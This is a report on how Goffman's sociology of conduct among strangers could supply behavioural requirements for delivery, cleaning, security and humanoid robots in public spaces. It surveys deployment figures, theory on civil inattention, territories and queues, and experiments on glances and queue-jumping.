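# The interaction order as a source of requirements for robots and other embodied AI in public spaces

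## Robots among strangers: the background

The sociologist Erving Goffman used the term "interaction order" for the rules and routines that govern how people behave in one another's physical presence. He wrote from the 1950s to the early 1980s, and much of his material came from strangers in streets, lifts, waiting rooms and shops. The rules cover matters such as who steps aside for whom, how long a glance may last and where a person may stand. Nearly everyone notices when somebody breaks one of these rules, though few people could list them.

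Robots now work in the same places. The engineers who build them, the companies that run them and the cities that allow them must decide how the robots should behave toward people who never asked for them. Goffman's rules are one place to look for an answer. Whether they can supply requirements for robots depends as much on evidence about people as about machines.

Goffman calls two people co-present when each can perceive the other and each can perceive that the other does so. Two travellers on opposite station platforms are co-present, since either could catch the other's eye, but a guard who watches them on a monitor is not co-present with them. Co-present people may enter into focused interaction, in which they share a single centre of attention, as in a conversation or a purchase at a counter. Far more often in public they stay in unfocused interaction, in which they adjust to one another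 without having any business together, as when two pedestrians each shift half a step to pass. The rules about glances, queues and personal space belong largely to unfocused interaction, as does most of what happens between a passer-by and a robot. A robot that takes a coffee order is in something like a focused interaction with the customer and an unfocused one with everybody who walks past.

Robots do not fit the definition of co-presence neatly. A robot's sensors may detect a pedestrian from far away, but the pedestrian often cannot tell that this has happened or how the robot will respond.

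### The machines and their numbers

This report covers machines that move or stand among members of the public. Sidewalk delivery robots are wheeled boxes that carry meals and groceries over the last stretch to a customer. Cleaning robots scrub the floors of stations and shopping centres, and patrol robots make security rounds. Humanoids are shaped roughly like people, and robot dogs walk on four legs.

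Figures for how many robots are out in public are patchy, and the headline numbers tend to be too high. In *Serve Robotics’ revenue forecast to surge nearly tenfold to $26 million*, Kataria (2026) reported that Serve, an American sidewalk delivery company, had roughly 2,050 deployed robots in 44 cities across 14 states at the end of March 2026. Deployed robots are not necessarily working, and in its own results for April to June, Serve Robotics (2026) reported an average of 792 robots making deliveries, up from 160 a year before. That figure includes indoor robots, since the company bought a maker of hospital robots in 2026. The robots were available for a total of 9,809 hours a day, or about twelve hours each.

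University campuses have had delivery robots for longer than most cities. At Ohio State University, 125 Avride robots make about 1,500 deliveries on a typical day, according to Axios' *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026). Starship, which began campus delivery in 2019 and expanded it to 67 campuses, announced in May 2026 that it was turning to grocery delivery in the United States. Avride has taken over 21 of its campuses. Starship's move probably changes who meets its robots, since most passers-by on a campus are potential customers who see the same machines every day, while a shopping street has a larger share of people who have never ordered from a robot and never will.

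Sales figures cover more kinds of robot but give less information about public places. Suppliers sold almost 250,000 professional service robots worldwide in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026). The federation counted sales by a sample of 238 suppliers and did not scale the figure up to the whole industry. Nearly half of the robots were for transport and logistics, and many of those never meet the public. In the previous year's edition, summarised in *Service robots see global growth boom*, the federation named indoor transport away from public traffic as the most important use in that group. It also counted more than 42,000 hospitality robots for 2024, mostly machines for guidance, information and telepresence, and more than 25,000 cleaning robots. It counted only 3,100 security robots that year, including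 search-and-rescue machines.

Humanoids get a lot of attention relative to their numbers. The 2026 yearbook is the first to count their sales, according to *World Robotics Service Robots 2026* (2026), from the German science news service idw. The total for 2025 was about 7,000 full-size machines (taller than 140 centimetres), and the International Federation of Robotics adds that current applications often still need a remote human operator. A passer-by who meets a humanoid may therefore be responding to an operator's decisions, with no way of knowing it.

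Driverless cars are a useful comparison because they operate on a far larger scale. Waymo (2026), the largest American operator, reported more than 400,000 rides a week in February. By November, according to FutureSearch, a company spokesperson put the figure at over half a million, and Sacra puts the fleet at about 4,000 vehicles in 14 cities. But roads already have a written code, with lanes, signals, rights of way and police to enforce them. Sidewalks and lobbies have very little of this, and people there manage mostly by unwritten rules. A robot's designer can't use a highway code to work out whether a delivery robot or a man reading a menu in a restaurant window has the right of way.

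### Users and bystanders

A bystander is a person who meets a robot without having chosen to use it. Some papers use the longer phrase "incidentally co-present person". Research on robots has traditionally focused more on users. The textbook *Human–Robot Interaction* (Bartneck, Belpaeme and colleagues, 2024) explains in its introduction that robots have taken so long to enter daily life because it is hard to design them for unfolding interactions "with diverse users over long periods of time". It adds that engineers need insight from the social sciences to do this. Both points also apply to bystanders, although a bystander may be near the robot for only four seconds and never see it again.

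In *Observations of atypical users from a pilot deployment*, Blair, Gregory and Foster (2025) describe how study participants differ from members of the public. A participant has probably answered a poster or an email, has read an information sheet and has agreed in advance to deal with the robot. Researchers may have trained them or stood beside them the first time. In a longer study, participants return for several sessions and form an idea of how the robot works. None of this is certain in a public place, where the person most likely did not expect a robot.

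The lack of consent matters because a pedestrian who dislikes a delivery robot can only step off the sidewalk or take another street, whereas a customer can order from somebody else. Bystanders also lack training and the customer's app, which shows a map and sends a message when the robot arrives. They have to work out from the robot's movements alone where it is going and whether it will stop. A meeting lasts seconds, so they have little time to learn from a mistake, and a signal that takes a week of practice to understand is useless to someone who sees it once. Whatever a robot must do for bystanders therefore has to work at the first meeting, without instructions.

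People can move between the two groups. A student who orders a pizza at eight is a bystander to other people's deliveries at nine. People who live on a delivery route meet the robots daily and presumably learn how they behave, but these bystanders still have no say over them. Designers have to plan for the hardest case, a person with neither familiarity nor a say.

### Why avoiding collisions is not enough

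Imagine a delivery robot that brings lunch orders to an office building and has to cross the lobby to reach the lifts. Two women are talking near the entrance, a little over a metre apart. The robot's planning software calculates that the gap between them is wide enough, and the robot drives through it. Both women step back and stop talking until it has gone. Five people are queuing for the reception desk. The robot halts between the desk and the head of the queue to let a man with a trolley go by. The receptionist calls the next visitor, who looks at the robot, then at the receptionist, and stays where he is. After eight seconds the robot drives on. It then waits for a lift directly in front of the doors, so when they open the passengers have to edge out around it one at a time.

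The robot interrupted a conversation, held up a queue and obstructed a door, and perhaps a dozen people changed what they were doing because of it. People would have shown their annoyance at a human courier who did the same. But the robot touched nobody, and its log shows no emergency stop and a minimum clearance of thirty centimetres, so an engineer who checked only for collisions would pass it.

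A wider safety margin would fix only part of this. If the robot had to keep a metre away from everyone, it would have gone around the two women, but it might still have stopped at the head of the queue, where a metre of floor was free on every side. In a fuller lobby, it would have stopped more often and for longer. The conversation and the queue have no edges that a sensor can measure, because they consist of what several people are doing together. The floor between those people looks like any other floor.

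The scene is invented, but a church pilot run by Blair and colleagues came close to it. Their robot was a talking head on a stand, in a large working church in the United Kingdom that is also a visitor attraction. For three days it asked departing visitors survey questions and answered their questions about the building's history. The robot could not move, but it still got in people's way. Whenever somebody talked to it, people gathered to watch, and the crowd disrupted the flow of visitors through the church. Others stopped in front of it to read the information sign, and visitors who might have spoken to the robot saw them there and decided not to wait. Tourists who wanted a photograph leaned on the stand that held its microphone, and some stepped into the cordoned area with the power cables. A single researcher took field notes, without video or counts, so the pilot cannot show how common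 any of this is.

Social navigation is the branch of robotics that tries to make robots move among people acceptably as well as safely. Acceptable movement is hard to turn into a requirement, which is a statement of what a system must do, specific enough that a test can show whether it does. Collision avoidance makes a good requirement because a tester can count contacts. But if the requirement were "the robot shall be considerate in lobbies", two testers could watch the same crossing and disagree about whether the robot had met it. Something like "when two people stand facing each other less than two metres apart, and a way around them is free, the robot goes around" is much closer, because a tester can put two actors in a hall, run the robot fifty times and count how often it goes around. The figures are made up for illustration, and a real requirement would need reasons for them. It would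 also need a reason to protect conversations in the first place, which a theory of conduct among strangers might provide.

### Two questions

People might apply the rules of co-presence to robots, giving a robot the brief glance and the bit of room that they give a stranger. Or they might treat it like a fountain or a parked bicycle, which people stare at, lean on and walk around without a thought. The visitors' conduct in the church suggests that people will not simply extend the rules to robots. Some looked steadily at the robot while it spoke to them, then walked off without replying. Children and adults touched its face and head, and one person tried to roll the head around, which few of them would have done to a human guide.

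The rules of the interaction order may yield requirements for robots even if people don't apply those rules to robots. The two women in the lobby lose the thread of their conversation whether they take the robot for a sort of person or a sort of trolley. On this view, the rules protect arrangements among people, and a machine can upset those arrangements even if nobody regards it as a party to the interaction order. But some breaches may hurt only because a person commits them. A stranger's stare is unpleasant partly because there is somebody behind it, and a camera pointed the same way may be unpleasant for other reasons or not at all. The rules could therefore differ in whether people must apply them to robots before they yield requirements.

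Blair and colleagues report that one visitor to the church did not want the robot to start talking, because it might spoil the quiet for others and because the visitor did not want other people to look at them. A single comment is weak evidence, but it illustrates how a robot could embarrass someone in front of strangers even if that person felt they owed the robot nothing.

The evidence on these two questions comes in several kinds, which are best kept apart because their weaknesses differ. Theory comes first because it states the rules, and then come experiments that test whether people follow them with one another. The argument for extending the rules to machines needs separate treatment, because no experiment can settle what a robot ought to do. Laboratory experiments with robots can isolate a cause, such as the distance at which a robot passes, but their participants have agreed to be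 there and so are not quite bystanders. Field studies observe real bystanders, but it is harder to tell from them why people acted as they did. Complaints and incident reports cover only cases that somebody thought worth reporting, so they show what can go wrong but very little about how often. Tests come last, because a tester needs to know which rule a robot should follow before measuring whether it does.

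## What the theory says about conduct among strangers

Goffman thought of the rules of public conduct as something like a traffic code. In *Behavior in Public Places* (1963), he described a social order as the result of norms that govern how people pursue their aims, whatever those aims are. A driver must stop at a red light whether he is going to a funeral or a football match. Similarly, a man may cross a station concourse on any errand, provided that he doesn't stare, shove or walk between two people who are talking.

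The rules concern what people do more than what they feel. In *Interaction Ritual* (1967, reissued 1982), Goffman proposed to leave individual psychology aside and study how the acts of people in one another's presence relate to each other. A woman who looks away from a stranger's torn coat has kept the rule, even if she is very curious about it. This helps anyone writing requirements, because a tester can observe conduct.

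*Behavior in Public Places* deals mostly with attention, while *Relations in Public* (1971) deals with movement, territory and the repair of offences. Goffman argued in "The Interaction Order" (1983), his presidential address to the American Sociological Association, that face-to-face conduct deserves study in its own right and is only loosely tied to larger structures such as class.

### Civil inattention

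When two strangers approach each other on a pavement, they glance at each other while still some way apart, then use small gestures to settle which side each will take. At about eight feet (2.4 metres) they lower their eyes until they have passed, which Goffman compared to drivers dimming their lights. He called this pattern of glancing and then looking away civil inattention. One person's eyes may pass over the other's, but without the sign of recognition that acquaintances would give.

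The glance shows the other person that somebody has noticed them and counts them as present. Looking away then shows that they are not a target of curiosity, fear or hostility. A person can therefore breach the norm by leaving out either part. Someone who keeps looking is staring, and Goffman's extreme case was the "hate stare" that some white people in the American South gave to Black passers-by. Someone who acts as if the other person were not there gives them nonperson treatment, as employers often did with servants. Smith's *Interaction in Public Places* gives the example of pedestrians who ignore a homeless person's request for money.

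Failing to glance at a stranger is not always an insult, however. Nobody on a crowded pavement can look at everyone, and *Civil inattention* (2023), a University of Helsinki study, found that passers-by often don't look at all and that this carries no apparent penalty. Ignoring someone probably becomes nonperson treatment only when the situation calls for some notice, such as when they have just spoken or one is about to reach across them.

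Sharon and Koops (2021), in *The ethics of inattention*, argue that civil inattention protects privacy where no walls separate people. In their example, a passenger on a crowded tram overhears a man arguing with his wife on the phone and keeps her eyes on the list of stops. They compare civil inattention with two attitudes described by the sociologist Georg Simmel: the reserve of city dwellers, who shut out other people to protect themselves from too many impressions, and discretion, which means not seeking to know more about others than they choose to reveal. Civil inattention is closer to discretion, but the other person must also be able to see it. If a man on the tram decides not to read his neighbour's letter but keeps his face turned toward it, he is discreet, but she can't tell, so he isn't showing civil inattention.

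Civil inattention also protects people from unwanted conversation, because eye contact is the usual way to open one. *The social organization of (in-)attention* (Bergmann and Peräkylä, 2024) describes how people in airport waiting areas turn their bodies away and avoid eye contact. In a packed lift, passengers look at the ceiling or the floor indicator. A newspaper or a phone serves the same purpose, and Goffman called such props involvement shields.

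Goffman held that the right to civil inattention depends partly on proper behaviour, so a man who shouts in a library can't complain that everyone is looking. But people are supposed to act as if they hadn't noticed small lapses, such as a sneeze or a tear in someone's trousers, and Sharon and Koops think the norm is most useful in these cases. Having to earn civil inattention is harsher on people whose appearance draws attention through no fault of their own. Bergmann and Peräkylä mention people with facial disfigurements or Tourette syndrome, who may try hard to be inconspicuous while strangers try hard to pretend they haven't noticed anything.

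Goffman also thought that people expect each other's activity to be roughly understandable. A family watching a repairman does not follow what he is doing with the wires, but they know he is fixing the television, and that is enough. A man who stands motionless facing a wall may unsettle everybody in the room although he has done nothing to them. This expectation is separate from politeness, and it may be the more important of the two for a machine whose purpose passers-by can't guess.

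### Passing and walking together

*Relations in Public* defines a "vehicular unit" as a shell controlled by a human pilot, usually from inside. Ships and armoured cars have thick shells, bicycles leave the rider exposed, and a pedestrian's shell is only clothes and skin. A delivery robot fits the definition awkwardly because its pilot may be a program or a person in a distant office.

Differences between pavements and roads help to explain why informal rules are enough on pavements. People use roads mainly to get somewhere, but they also shop, talk and eat on pavements, and the order among walkers has to leave room for all of this. Walkers can twist or duck a fraction of a second before a collision, and if they do collide, they rarely do much damage. Drivers can't rely on either, which is one reason roads need stricter rules.

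Goffman described how pedestrians move on American downtown streets. Walkers sort themselves into two opposing streams, usually keeping to the right. People in a hurry use the kerb side, while the side near the buildings is slowest because of window shoppers and people coming out of doors. At a crossing the streams break down, and two broad fronts of people walk toward each other.

These patterns depend on two habits, body gloss and scanning. In body gloss, a walker uses their whole body to show others their direction, speed and determination. In scanning, walkers check people who come within three or four paving squares in front of them, then stop attending to them if no collision seems likely. The area they check is an oval that extends farthest ahead and only a little to each side, and it shrinks as the street fills up.

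When a quick look leaves two walkers unsure what the other will do, one of them may hold an obvious course and check that the other has seen it. If that fails, one can signal a proposal, and Goffman noticed that the other person usually agrees if the proposal gives them a slight advantage. Eventually one of them makes the move that reveals what they intend, which Goffman called the critical sign. Shortly afterwards they reach the establishment point, when both know what each will do and both know that the other knows. Two people who meet on a pavement and step the same way three times in a row keep missing this point.

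People who are visibly together form what Goffman called a "with". They stay close enough to talk easily and to keep others from coming between them. Any member can start talking to another without an excuse. Outsiders treat the group as one party and walk around it, though they would walk between two strangers. Goffman observed that people who are alone are easier to approach and often do more to show that they have a proper reason for being where they are, for instance by looking at a watch.

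### Territories of the self

According to Smith, Goffman placed claims at the centre of social organisation. A claim is a person's entitlement to hold, use or control something, which other people respect by keeping away. The essay "The Territories of the Self", in *Relations in Public*, lists eight kinds of territory that people claim.

Personal space is the area around a person where someone else's arrival feels like an encroachment. It extends further in front than behind, and it changes with circumstances. Taking the seat next to a stranger is acceptable in a full railway carriage but alarming in an empty one. *Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* describes the belief that personal space is stable as a misconception, so a requirement that set a single distance for every setting would often be wrong.

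A stall is a clearly bounded space, such as a chair, a parking space or a telephone box, that somebody can hold temporarily on an all-or-nothing basis. Its holder can often leave it for a few minutes without losing it, which is impossible with personal space. Use space is the area that a person needs for a task. Visitors to a gallery walk behind somebody who is looking at a painting, or duck as they pass in front, because they can see what the viewer is doing. The viewer's claim to that space ends when they move on.

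A turn is a person's place in the order in which people receive something, and it need not be tied to a particular spot. The sheath is the skin and the clothes that cover it. Possessional territory is the belongings people keep around them, such as a coat or a bag. Goffman extended it to include control over shared things, such as a window or a radio.

The information preserve covers facts that people expect to control while others are present, including what is in their pockets or on their phone. It also covers what others can learn by looking hard at them, so staring is a territorial offence as well as a failure of civil inattention. The conversational preserve is a person's control over who may draw them into talk and when. People already talking to each other share a conversational preserve, and may expect others not to break in or listen. The two women in the office lobby shared such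 a preserve when the robot drove between them.

People show what they claim with markers. Someone might leave sunglasses on a beach chair to claim the whole chair, and Goffman called such objects central markers. Boundary markers, such as an armrest or the bar between two customers' groceries on a checkout belt, show where one claim ends and the next begins. A name written inside a book is an ear marker, after the notches that farmers cut in the ears of livestock. Markers work only if others can read them, which can take skill. Smith describes a police unit, discussed by the sociologist Harvey Sacks, that towed abandoned cars and had to tell them apart from cars that somebody still wanted. A street cleaner who finds a blanket in a doorway has to make a similar judgment.

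A person can violate a territory by standing in it, touching it, looking into it, filling it with noise or speaking to its owner without cause. The traces a body leaves, such as a smell, crumbs on a table or the warmth of a seat, can also violate a territory. Goffman distinguished intrusion, where somebody enters another's territory, from obtrusion, where somebody claims more than their share. A passenger who puts a bag on the next seat of a full train is obtruding, because the bag takes up a seat that a standing passenger could use.

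The practical loss is often small, but people mind a great deal because, Goffman argued, territories are tied to a person's standing in the eyes of others. *The co-creation of meaningful action*, an article on his sociology, explains that violations of personal space or private information can call into question a person's "face", their socially recognised image of themselves. Goffman made a similar point about physical interference, which harms victims partly by making them look helpless in front of others.

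### Repairing a breach

People brush against each other and reach across each other all day, and this usually causes no trouble because they repair the offence at once. Goffman called this remedial work, and its purpose is to change what an act means. For example, a man who steps on a stranger's foot can apologise so that the stranger takes it as an accident.

The offender can give an account, apologise or make a request. An account explains the act in a way that makes him seem less responsible for it, as when he says that the bus lurched. In an apology, he accepts the blame but sides with the rule he broke. Goffman described this as splitting oneself into a guilty part and a part that agrees such behaviour is wrong. A request comes before the act or just as it begins, and asks the person who might object for permission: "Could I just get past?" The other person then usually grants relief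 ("that's all right"), and the offender may thank them. If the victim says nothing, the offender can't be sure that the matter is closed and may apologise again.

Much of this happens without words. A raised hand, a grimace or an exaggerated step back can serve as an apology to everybody nearby. A pedestrian who turns round abruptly in the middle of a street may slap a pocket to suggest, without being asked, that they have forgotten their keys. These gestures show that the rules allow imperfect conduct but seem to require anyone who has caused trouble to show some awareness of it.

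### The queue

A queue shows everyone the order in which people arrived. The person at the front goes next, and the others can work out their turn by looking at who stands ahead. In "The Interaction Order", Goffman used "first come, first served" as an example of a rule that sets aside people's rank and connections outside the queue. A surgeon and a cleaner who want stamps wait in the order they arrived. The rule is fair in only one sense, since it takes no account of who has the most urgent need.

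A person joins a queue by standing at the end, facing the same way as the others and close enough to the last person to seem part of the line. Newcomers who aren't sure whether somebody is waiting ask. When the queue moves, people are supposed to close the gap, because a space of two or three metres suggests that the queue has ended or that the person behind the space has dropped out. An object that stops in such a gap makes it harder to tell who is queuing and where the line ends, even if everyone can easily walk around it.

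Members of a queue can leave briefly and keep their places. They usually ask a neighbour, who becomes a witness to the claim, or leave a bag as a marker. The neighbour's memory matters because people who joined later have seen only a bag. How long a member can be away depends on the queue. Two minutes may be too long in a bakery queue, while someone who has camped overnight for concert tickets can probably go and find breakfast.

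Lending a place in a queue is more awkward, because the delay falls mostly on people who did not agree to it. A woman near the front who lets her friend in beside her loses little, but everyone behind her waits longer. If she lets the friend in behind her, she loses nothing herself. People often accept that one member of a family has been holding a place for the rest, perhaps because they regard the family as a "with" that needs a single service. Five friends who each want a separate ticket have a weaker case. A stranger who asks to go first because their train is about to leave is making a request in Goffman's sense, though usually only the next person in line gets the chance to refuse.

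People in a queue mostly enforce its order themselves. The person directly behind an intruder is best placed to object, because they have seen the intrusion and lost a place. People further back lose just as much but may not have noticed, and those ahead lose nothing. Objecting draws attention and risks a quarrel, so people may hope that someone else will do it. A clerk at the counter can settle the matter by refusing to serve the intruder. Experimenters have tested how people respond to queue-jumpers, and the results are covered with the other experiments on these norms.

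### Order made on the spot

Ethnomethodology, a branch of sociology that Harold Garfinkel founded in the 1950s and 1960s, studies the methods by which people make ordinary scenes recognisable to one another. It rejects the idea that people carry a list of rules in their heads and apply them, though the rules described so far may sound like such a list. Garfinkel's central idea was accountability, by which he meant that people act so that others can see what they are doing and why. The term has little to do with blame here. A woman who stops at a kerb, looks both ways and leans forward shows that she is about to cross, and drivers can act on that. Goffman had also noticed that conduct is supposed to be understandable, but Garfinkel thought that social order consists of people making their actions understandable in this way.

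Smith explains the difference through Lincoln Ryave and James Schenkein's 1974 study of walking. Ryave and Schenkein were more interested in how people walk so that others recognise them as together than in rules such as "don't walk through a couple who are holding hands". Companions match their pace, adjust the distance between them and turn at the same moment. An oncoming pedestrian who goes around them treats them as a unit, which helps to keep them one. On this account, the members of a with and the people around it keep producing it, and it can dissolve in a few steps.

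John Lee and Rod Watson made a similar argument from video they gathered in Paris and Manchester. They noted that people in public places appear to one another under categories such as "browser", "potential customer" and "walker-through". Some categories, such as "next-in-line" and "back-of-queue", exist only because of a moving line, and a different person becomes next in line each time the clerk serves someone. Lee and Watson regarded rules like "keep to the right" as shorthand for many practices that people carry out together.

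A case from Kenneth Liberman, which Smith also recounts, shows why the difference matters. Students cross a busy intersection while talking to each other, apparently unaware of the traffic. An observer with a stored rule that pedestrians must check for cars would count them as offenders. The drivers instead recognize the students' obliviousness as a method of getting across, and wait or edge forward accordingly.

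If this is right, no list of rules can be complete, and a designer who programs one will keep meeting cases it doesn't cover. Requirements can still be useful. Smith presents ethnomethodology as supplying the "how" to Goffman's "what", and people who make order on the spot still produce regular results, such as queues in which most people get served in turn. Designers can base a requirement on the signs that people themselves use, such as facing direction, spacing and pace, and can specify that the system must respond when those signs change. The requirement will be weaker if they assume that a line of people is a queue because the line is straight.

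### Whose rules these are

Goffman took his material largely from North America and Britain in the middle of the twentieth century. He did his doctoral fieldwork in a Shetland island community and much of his later observation in the United States, and he relied heavily on etiquette manuals, whose readers were mostly middle class. The rules he found may not hold elsewhere. Acceptable distances and lengths of gaze vary between cultures, and people do not wait in lines in every society. Goffman often acknowledged this limit by writing "in our society" or "in America", but he did not systematically compare societies to show which rules apply elsewhere.

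Goffman's defenders can answer that the general form of his theory applies across societies better than its details do. Any crowded city probably has some way for people to claim a seat or a turn, and some way to apologise for bumping into someone. This seems plausible, but it is a guess about human societies that the theory alone doesn't establish. A designer would still have a lot to find out, because a robot needs a specific distance to keep from people and a specific way of waiting, and those details are the most likely to vary between cities.

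A more serious criticism is that people don't extend these courtesies equally. Carol Gardner documented how often women receive remarks, stares and other unwanted attention from men in public, as if a woman alone were incomplete and anybody could approach her. For a woman who expects this every day, civil inattention is something other people receive. Smith also finds that Goffman's own examples are narrow, and many seem to take the point of view of a wary, white, middle-class man in the city. When Goffman discussed how pedestrians listen for steps behind them, for example, he contrasted "middle-class" surroundings with "ghetto streets".

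In a more complicated case, Mitchell Duneier and Harvey Molotch recorded homeless Black men in New York who called out to middle-class white women and kept talking when the women gave the short, delayed answers that normally end a conversation. Duneier and Molotch called this interactional vandalism. The men clearly violated the women's conversational preserve. But they lived among people who routinely acted as if they weren't there, so they had reason to feel that the rules of polite distance protected other people. This doesn't excuse the harassment, but it shows that two people who meet can have very different experiences of whether the norms protect them.

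One reply is that such cases confirm the norms. The women Gardner describes can name what is wrong with a stare or a remark because the men have broken a standard, and Goffman used racist staring to explain civil inattention. Lyn Lofland, who extended his work on cities, pointed out that breaches attract notice while strangers of all kinds treat each other civilly most of the time. Goffman also warned in "The Interaction Order" that people go along with arrangements for many reasons, so their compliance doesn't prove that they find an arrangement fair or would miss it. His warning is a reason for caution in deriving requirements directly from observed behaviour, since the people who step aside most readily may be the ones who have learned that others won't.

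These replies don't fully answer an objection from Anne Rawls and Waverly Duck, who argue that American society has developed separate interaction orders, one white and one Black, with different expectations of proper conduct. If so, two people may each follow the rules they know and still find each other rude. Rawls and Duck also discuss Black people who had the police called on them in a coffee shop, in waffle houses and in their own mother's front yard. They had done nothing unusual, and the problem was the callers' sense of who looked normal in the place. A security robot that learned from such callers what "out of place" means would repeat their judgement on every patrol.

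## Experiments on whether people keep these norms with one another

Goffman described public conduct through examples and rarely used counts. Psychologists and sociologists have since tested some of his claims on strangers in streets, lifts, queues and libraries. To show that a norm exists, they need evidence that most people behave in a certain way and that people mind when somebody doesn't. For example, most pedestrians put up an umbrella in heavy rain, but this is a habit rather than a norm because nobody resents those who don't.

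### Breaking a rule on purpose

In a breaching experiment, researchers deliberately break an everyday rule and record how people respond. The method suits rules that people agree on but notice only when someone breaks them. Garfinkel had his students behave like lodgers in their parents' homes. The students were polite and distant, and their families became bewildered, embarrassed and angry. He regarded these breaches as demonstrations rather than experiments. The psychologist Stanley Milgram brought the method closer to an experiment by comparing several versions of a breach and counting the responses.

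In a study that Milgram published with John Sabini in 1978, students asked seated passengers on the New York subway to give up their seats. When the students gave no reason, 56% of passengers stood up and another 12% slid over to make room. When they explained that they couldn't read a book standing up, only 37% stood. Milgram thought that passengers who heard no reason imagined a good one, such as illness, and that hearing a trivial reason prevented this. If so, people respond to what they think a breach means, and a high rate of compliance doesn't prove there was no rule against asking. The students felt such a rule, since many found the request so hard to make that they gave up.

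The method has other limits. The person who breaks the rule is usually a student, often a nervous one, and people might respond differently to somebody older or more threatening. Researchers usually expose the same people to a breach only once, so the results can't show whether people would get used to one that happened every day. An observer also can't tell a person who minds but stays quiet from one who doesn't care.

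### Glances between strangers

Mark Cary (1978) was among the first to look for civil inattention in passing pedestrians. He photographed people with a hidden camera as they passed each other on a university campus, and found none of the distinct head movements that Goffman's description would suggest. Ilkka Arminen and Anna Heino, who review this work in *Civil inattention*, think his recording methods were inadequate. A person can glance at someone and look away without moving their head, so photographs of heads could easily miss the glance.

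Five years later, *Civil Inattention Exists – in Elevators* (Zuckerman, Miserandino and Bernieri, 1983) reported the opposite result. Two experimenters, a man and a woman, rode in lifts with 320 people who were otherwise alone. About half of the riders looked briefly at the experimenter at the start and then avoided further eye contact, and 35% added one or two more glances. The median glance lasted 0.35 seconds. In two further studies, the experimenters either glanced at the rider and looked away, avoided eye contact altogether or stared for the whole ride. Riders rated the glance followed by looking away most favourably, which shows that people prefer this pattern as well as follow it.

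The two results conflict partly because of the measurements and partly because of the places. Someone standing in a lift can see another person's eyes far better than a hidden camera can record them. A lift also keeps two strangers close together with nothing to do, so a rider who never looks up may seem to be doing it deliberately. *On Doing Being a Stranger* (Hirschauer, 2005) treats lifts as a place where people must make an effort to stay uninvolved with each other. Pedestrians, by contrast, are near each other for only a few seconds and have somewhere to go.

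In 2017, Arminen and Heino ran a street experiment with better equipment than earlier studies had used. An experimenter walked a set route through a city centre with a small camera hidden on her chest. She wore ordinary clothes, a sun hat with dark sunglasses that covered her face, or an abaya and niqab. The researchers sampled 100 passings for each outfit and timed people's gazes frame by frame. When she wore ordinary clothes, 49% of passers-by didn't look at her, 48% gave her one or two short glances, and only 3% looked longer or more closely than civil inattention allows. That last figure rose to 45% for the sun hat and 48% for the niqab, and the difference between those two was not statistically significant.

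The experiment supports the rule against staring, at least toward people who look ordinary. The evidence for the opening glance is weaker. Half of the passers-by left it out, and neither the experimenter nor her assistant noticed anything odd about them. Single short glances at the experimenter had a median length of 0.06 seconds, about a sixth of the median in the lifts. Arminen and Heino suggest the other person may be aware of such a glance at the edge of attention, but they didn't test this. It is hard to see how a glance the other person may not notice could show them respect, as Goffman thought it did.

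Wesselmann, Cardoso and colleagues (2012), in *To be looked at as though air*, tested how being acknowledged or ignored by a stranger affects people. On a large campus in the American Midwest, a young woman walked toward passers-by and either made eye contact, made eye contact and smiled, or looked past their ear at eye level as if nobody were there. A second woman then asked them how disconnected they felt from other people. The sample of 317 people included a comparison group. People who had received eye contact, with or without a smile, reported feeling less disconnected than those the first woman had looked through.

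This result may differ from the Helsinki one, in which nobody missed the glance, because the woman on the campus looked toward people and deliberately didn't acknowledge them, while most pedestrians in Helsinki were simply looking somewhere else. The difference matters for robots that companies program to ignore pedestrians. People also differ in how they feel about strangers' attention. *Urban interaction ritual*, Horgan's study of rude strangers, draws on interviews with 326 people about their most recent encounter with one and distinguishes "uncivil attention" from "uncivil inattention". The interviews show that people can object to either, but they can't show how often an ordinary failure to glance gives offence.

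Miles Patterson and colleagues (2002) tested how pedestrians respond to a stranger's glance. Students working with the researchers avoided looking at an oncoming pedestrian, looked at them, or looked and smiled. Pedestrians were more likely to glance at students who looked at them, and more likely still if the students also smiled. When the students looked without smiling, women received a much higher proportion of glances than men. Patterson and other colleagues (2007) later compared the United States with Japan and found that Japanese pedestrians responded less, with fewer smiles, nods and greetings. The norm of returning a stranger's friendly look therefore varies considerably by country, and probably by neighbourhood too.

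Mobile eye trackers, which people wear like glasses, now let researchers record where walkers look. *Eye contact avoidance in crowds* (Hessels, Benjamins and colleagues, 2022) reviews two earlier experiments. In one, people in a waiting room hardly looked at a stranger sitting there but did look at one on video. In the other, walkers on a campus looked at passers-by more from a distance than up close. Both results fit the idea that people look away to avoid starting an interaction.

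Hessels and colleagues fitted eye trackers to 62 visitors at a Dutch science festival and told about half of them to avoid eye contact. Those visitors did so mainly by pointing their heads and eyes at the floor, so people can get through a crowd without looking at faces. In a smaller experiment, reported in *Task-related gaze control in human crowd navigation*, Hessels, van Doorn and colleagues (2020) asked 11 people to walk through a moving crowd twice, and the second time also to report whether oncoming people made eye contact. They walked at a similar speed both times and avoided collisions. Eye trackers measure gaze much better than a hidden camera does, but wearers know their gaze is being recorded and may stare less because of it.

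### Intruders in queues

In New York in 1978, Milgram's graduate students carried out the best-known experiment on queues, which Milgram and colleagues published in 1986. An intruder walked up to the space between the third and fourth person in a line, said, "Excuse me, I'd like to get in here," stepped in and faced forward. The intruder left after a minute, or as soon as somebody told them to go. The students did this in 129 lines at ticket counters, betting shops and similar places, sometimes with two intruders. In some lines, one or two of Milgram's helpers were already standing directly behind the gap as "buffers" who did nothing.

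At least one person objected in 54% of the lines with one intruder and no buffer, and in 91% of those with two intruders. Across the whole experiment, people objected verbally in about a fifth of the lines and used dirty looks or gestures in about 15%. They took physical action in 10%, but this included a tap on the shoulder as well as a push. Krawczyk, Gronek and colleagues (2014), in *If others jump to the queue front, how long I will wait?*, reproduce the original paper's rates of objection by position when there was no buffer.

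| Position in the line | One intruder | Two intruders |
|---|---|---|
| Second person ahead of the gap | 4.5% | 4.3% |
| Directly ahead of the gap | 22.7% | 21.7% |
| Directly behind the gap | 36.4% | 86.9% |
| Second person behind | 14.3% | 43.5% |
| Third person behind | 0% | 9.1% |
| Fourth person behind | 0% | 0% |

Everyone behind the point of intrusion lost the same amount of time, but objections dropped off within two or three places. The person directly ahead lost no time, yet still objected in more than a fifth of lines. Milgram and colleagues concluded that "cost alone cannot account for all our results".

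When a silent buffer stood directly behind a single intruder, the second person back objected 17% of the time, compared with 14% without a buffer, so people didn't make up for the buffer's silence. With two intruders, the second person objected in 20% of lines with a buffer, compared with 43.5% when the person directly behind the intruders was an ordinary member of the public, who usually complained. People may find it easier to back up an objection than to start one, although each of these percentages comes from only about 20 lines.

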